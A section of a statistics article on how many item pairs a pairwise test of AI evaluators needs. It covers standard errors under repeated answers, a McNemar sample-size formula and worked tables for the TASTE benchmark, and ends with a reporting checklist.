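Suppose the data variance is 0.12, the prediction variance is 0.08 and there are 92 pairs. One answer per pair gives a standard error of 4.7 percentage points, and four answers per pair reduce it to 3.9. Treating the 368 answers as separate pairs would wrongly give 2.3. More answers per pair cannot reduce the standard error below 3.6, because they add no new pairs.

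Having more researchers score the same proposals would make the reference answers more reliable but would not add pairs. Rewording a proposal is also repetition, since the idea stays the same. The variance estimate of Aronow and colleagues can include repeated answers, but grouping answers only by pair would still ignore the links between pairs that share a proposal.

### How many pairs a test needs

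Before running a test, a laboratory should decide what difference it wants to be able to detect. Power is the probability of finding a significant difference when a real one of that size exists, and a common target is 80%. If v is the expected share of discordant comparisons and δ is the difference in accuracy, the number of independent pairs needed at the 5% level is about

N = 7.85 × v / δ²

The 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.842, where 1.96 is the significance threshold and 0.842 gives 80% power. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many pairs. Kotawala uses v − δ² in place of v, which gives a slightly smaller number of pairs.

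For the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and the original, v was 17% and the difference was 8.3 points, so the formula gives 7.85 × 0.17 / 0.083², or about 190 pairs. Detecting a five-point difference with 20% discordant comparisons would take 7.85 × 0.20 / 0.05², or about 630 pairs.

| Discordant share and difference | Independent pairs | Variance factor 1.4 | Variance factor 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17%, 8.3 points | 190 | 270 | 340 |
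| 20%, 5 points | 630 | 880 | 1,130 |

The last two columns assume that each item still appears five times, so 880 pairs need about 350 items. Taking all 880 pairs from the same 120 proposals would increase k and require even more pairs.

The exact McNemar test needs more pairs than the formula gives. In Kotawala's simulations, which used 500 questions and were designed for 80% power, the test's median power was 76%. About 10% more pairs would make up the difference, and small tests may need a larger increase.

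The discordant share has to come from a pilot test or earlier results with similar evaluators. Calculators for two separate samples don't use it, so their answers can be very different from those of paired calculators. On 40 model comparisons from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that the formula for separate samples required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one. A common shortcut gives too few questions because it multiplies the sample size for one group by 1 minus the correlation between the two models' results. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, this gives 515 questions when the right number is 1,028.

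### What 92 pairs can distinguish

Turning the formula around gives the smallest difference that a test with 92 pairs has an 80% chance of detecting.

| Discordant share | Independent pairs | Variance factor 1.4 | Variance factor 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13 points | 15 points | 18 points |
| 30% | 16 points | 19 points | 21 points |
| 50% | 21 points | 24 points | 28 points |

Two models that are close to guessing and make unrelated errors are discordant on about half the pairs, so the last row may apply to many of the contrasts on TASTE. A factor of 1.4 is also plausible for TASTE if the correlation is about 0.05, because each pair shares a proposal with at least seven others on average. The best and worst of the nineteen models are only 19 points apart, so TASTE can just about separate them if they share many of their errors, but not if their errors are unrelated.

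Most of the differences people want to know about are much smaller. Confirming Claude Fable 5's one-point lead over Kimi K3 would take more than 23,000 independent pairs if the two models were discordant on 30% of them. Confirming a two-point advantage for direct comparison over separate scores would take about 3,900, even if the two formats were discordant on only 20%.

Distinguishing a single evaluator from guessing is easier, but 92 pairs are still few. An evaluator needs a true accuracy of about 64% to have an 80% chance of scoring significantly above 50%, or about 67% with a variance factor of 1.4. Fable 5's 60% is about 1.9 standard deviations above guessing if the pairs are independent, and about 1.6 if the variance factor is 1.4. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark is limited in what it can show about changes to a model's prompt or settings, because it has few pairs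 and they are not fully independent.

A version of TASTE would need about 240 independent pairs to detect a ten-point difference if 30% of comparisons were discordant, or 330 with a factor of 1.4. Such data are hard to collect. Baig and colleagues had four of their ten researchers judge another 24 research questions, but left those judgements out because agreement was much lower.

### A reporting checklist

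A report on a pairwise test of AI evaluators should include the following.

1. The number of pairs, the number of different items, and how often the most frequent item appears. "92 pairs from 50 proposals, at most ten uses each" tells a reader much more than "92 pairs".
2. The source of the reference answers, and human agreement with them on the same pairs.
3. The accuracy and number of pairs at each distance.
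4. The number of answers per pair, including both orders, repeated runs and different prompts, and the rule that turned them into one result. The rule for ties belongs here too.
5. Both discordant counts, the version of the McNemar test, and the number of contrasts tested.
6. The difference in accuracy with a 95% interval that allows for shared items, and the method behind it. For an item-based bootstrap, the report should say whether it corrected the excess variance.
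7. The result without the most frequent items. If an evaluator drops from 56% to 40%, as Haiku 4.5 did, readers need to know.
8. The difference the test was designed to detect, with the discordant share and variance factor assumed in planning it. If nobody planned the sample size, the report should give the smallest difference the test could reliably detect.
9. A file with one row per pair, containing the identity of both items, the reference answer and each evaluator's result. Anyone can then measure the correlation between linked pairs instead of assuming it.
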